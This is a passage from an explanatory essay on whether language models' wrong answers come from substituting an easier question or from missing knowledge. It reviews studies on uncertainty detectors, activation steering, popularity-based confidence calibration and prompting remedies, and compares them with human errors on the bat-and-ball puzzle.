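Uncertainty was almost useless for identifying the errors here. The profiles worked far better, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because the profiles contain the facts that settle the question. The high score shows that the errors are easy to identify given those facts, but it isn't evidence that the model registered them.

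The last column is more relevant to the hypothesis. If a stored fact conflicted with a plausible wrong answer and made the model less certain, uncertainty should predict errors better on questions where the model had the facts. It did not, except that one method based on internal activity improved from 0.65 to 0.73, which is at most weak evidence of such a conflict.

### Are people better at noticing?

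Students who answered "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem were less confident in that answer than in their answer to an easy control version with no catch. This doesn't show that people are more sensitive to substitution than models are, because the detector studies compare wrong answers with right answers to other questions of the same kind.

The car-wash experiment matches the human one more closely because it had a control version, about a coffee shop. The catch weakened the models' preference for walking but usually didn't reverse it over short distances, much as the students gave their wrong answer with less confidence. The human evidence closest to the detector studies comes from the question about Philadelphia. People who wrongly called it the capital were about as confident as those who correctly said it wasn't. On this limited evidence, people and models look rather similar when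 researchers make the same comparison.

Extra support for driving can weaken a model's preference for the tempting answer, so a weaker preference doesn't show that the model has registered that it is answering a different question. A student's lower confidence rating is also ambiguous, but the student can still go back to the puzzle before handing in the answer. A model that answers without thinking can't do this because it has already produced its reply.

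### What happens when researchers push the model towards the truth?

Remedies offer another kind of evidence, since a remedy that works can reveal what was wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tried *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They averaged the activity of certain attention heads over right answers ($F$) and over wrong ones ($H$), and added a multiple of the difference to the activity $E$ for a new question:

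$$E'=E+\alpha(F-H)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. On trivia questions, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors about facts that the model could state elsewhere, and 5% to 7% of errors about facts it had not produced in any of six attempts. Steering adds no facts about the world, so this difference supports distinguishing recall failures from ignorance.

The steering result is weaker support for substitution. A change of prompt had turned the first group of answers from right to wrong, so modest steering may be enough to reverse them, whatever caused the error. Steering also failed to correct at least 79% of the recall failures.

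Asking the model to reflect on its answer is closer to what Kahneman's System 2 is supposed to do. Simhi and colleagues compared such prompts with methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low or when a probe predicts an error. On confident recall failures, the prompts did worst and the probes did best, so the models' internal activity was a better guide to these errors than their responses when asked to reflect. Similarly, when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar entities. The bat-and-ball studies found that people do not always benefit from reconsidering their answers either.

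### Does it help to know how popular an answer is?

If popularity causes models to make errors, measuring it should help detect them. Ni and colleagues studied wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players, and trained a small network to estimate whether an answer was right. The network received the model's confidence (the average probability of the answer's tokens) and three measures of popularity: the subject's, the answer's, and how often the two appear together on Wikipedia. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

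Most of that fall has nothing to do with popularity. A standard correction called isotonic regression learns how often answers at each level of confidence are actually right. For example, if answers with 80% confidence are right only 40% of the time, it replaces 80% with 40%. This alone brought the average down to 0.305, which is 90% of the improvement:

$$\frac{0.765-0.305}{0.765-0.254}=\frac{0.460}{0.511}\approx 0.90$$

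The average is also a poor test by itself, because a rule that assigned 25% confidence to every answer, right or wrong, would do just as well on it. A more useful test is whether the corrected confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and popularity did help with that. With a cutoff to sort answers into right and wrong, confidence alone sorted 77.1% correctly, and adding all three measures raised this to 83.7%.

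The gains fit poorly with the idea that fame causes the errors. Popularity helped most with films, where the share of correctly sorted answers rose from 81.9% to 91.4%, and least with players' birthplaces, where it rose from 68.7% to 71.8%. But only on the birthplace questions were ChatGPT's wrong answers much more famous than the right ones.

Most of the method's success came from measuring co-occurrence, because wrong answers tend to have weaker links to the subject. When ChatGPT named the right director, the typical film and director shared nine Wikipedia articles. When it named the wrong one, they shared two. A director who seldom appears alongside a film probably didn't direct it, so counting shared articles is a bit like looking the answer up. The method works because many errors are poorly supported guesses, as the ignorance account predicts. It would be less useful against an error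 like "Sydney", which often co-occurs with "Australia".

Ni and colleagues also had the models estimate the three measures themselves. The share of correctly sorted answers then rose only to 79.0%, so most of the benefit came from information outside the model. In either case, the correction changes only the model's confidence. It can help a model decide when to decline to answer, but it doesn't replace a wrong answer such as "Sydney" with the correct one, "Canberra".

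### Stating the condition or recalling the facts first

A remedy for substitution would make the model consider the part of the question it neglected. Stating the hidden condition helped with questions like the one about the car wash, whereas general instructions to check for problems made little difference. Models can evidently use a condition once it is stated, but they have trouble bringing it up themselves or giving it enough weight.

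Thinking corrected many recall failures and weakened the effect of fame. But a model that thinks may restate the question, recall facts, compare candidates or do all three, and we cannot tell from the improvement alone which step mattered.

Hu and colleagues propose more specific remedies, which they have not yet tested. A model could identify the decisive condition before it answers. It could also answer separate questions about the relevant facts and then reconsider or decline to answer if its main answer conflicts with them.

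Their published counts allow a rough estimate of what the second proposal could achieve. Of the 699 errors Claude Sonnet 4.6 made with little thinking, 424 came with two correct side answers. If it had followed its side answers whenever both pointed to the same scientist, and otherwise kept its original choice, it would have corrected all 424 and been left with 275 errors, lowering its error rate from 23.9% to 9.4%. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because two wrong side answers would sometimes overturn a right choice. With more thinking, Claude's actual error rate was 6.2%.

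Such a success would show that the side answers contained information the main answer had not used, but not that an easier question had replaced the original. To tell these apart, researchers could compare two short additions to the prompt. One would make the model repeat the decisive condition, such as "never received the Nobel Prize", without recalling anything about either scientist. The other would make it list each scientist's prizes without mentioning the condition. If repeating the condition corrected the answer, the model had probably dropped part of the question. If only listing the prizes corrected it, the model had probably kept the question but used a general association in place of a fact it had not retrieved.
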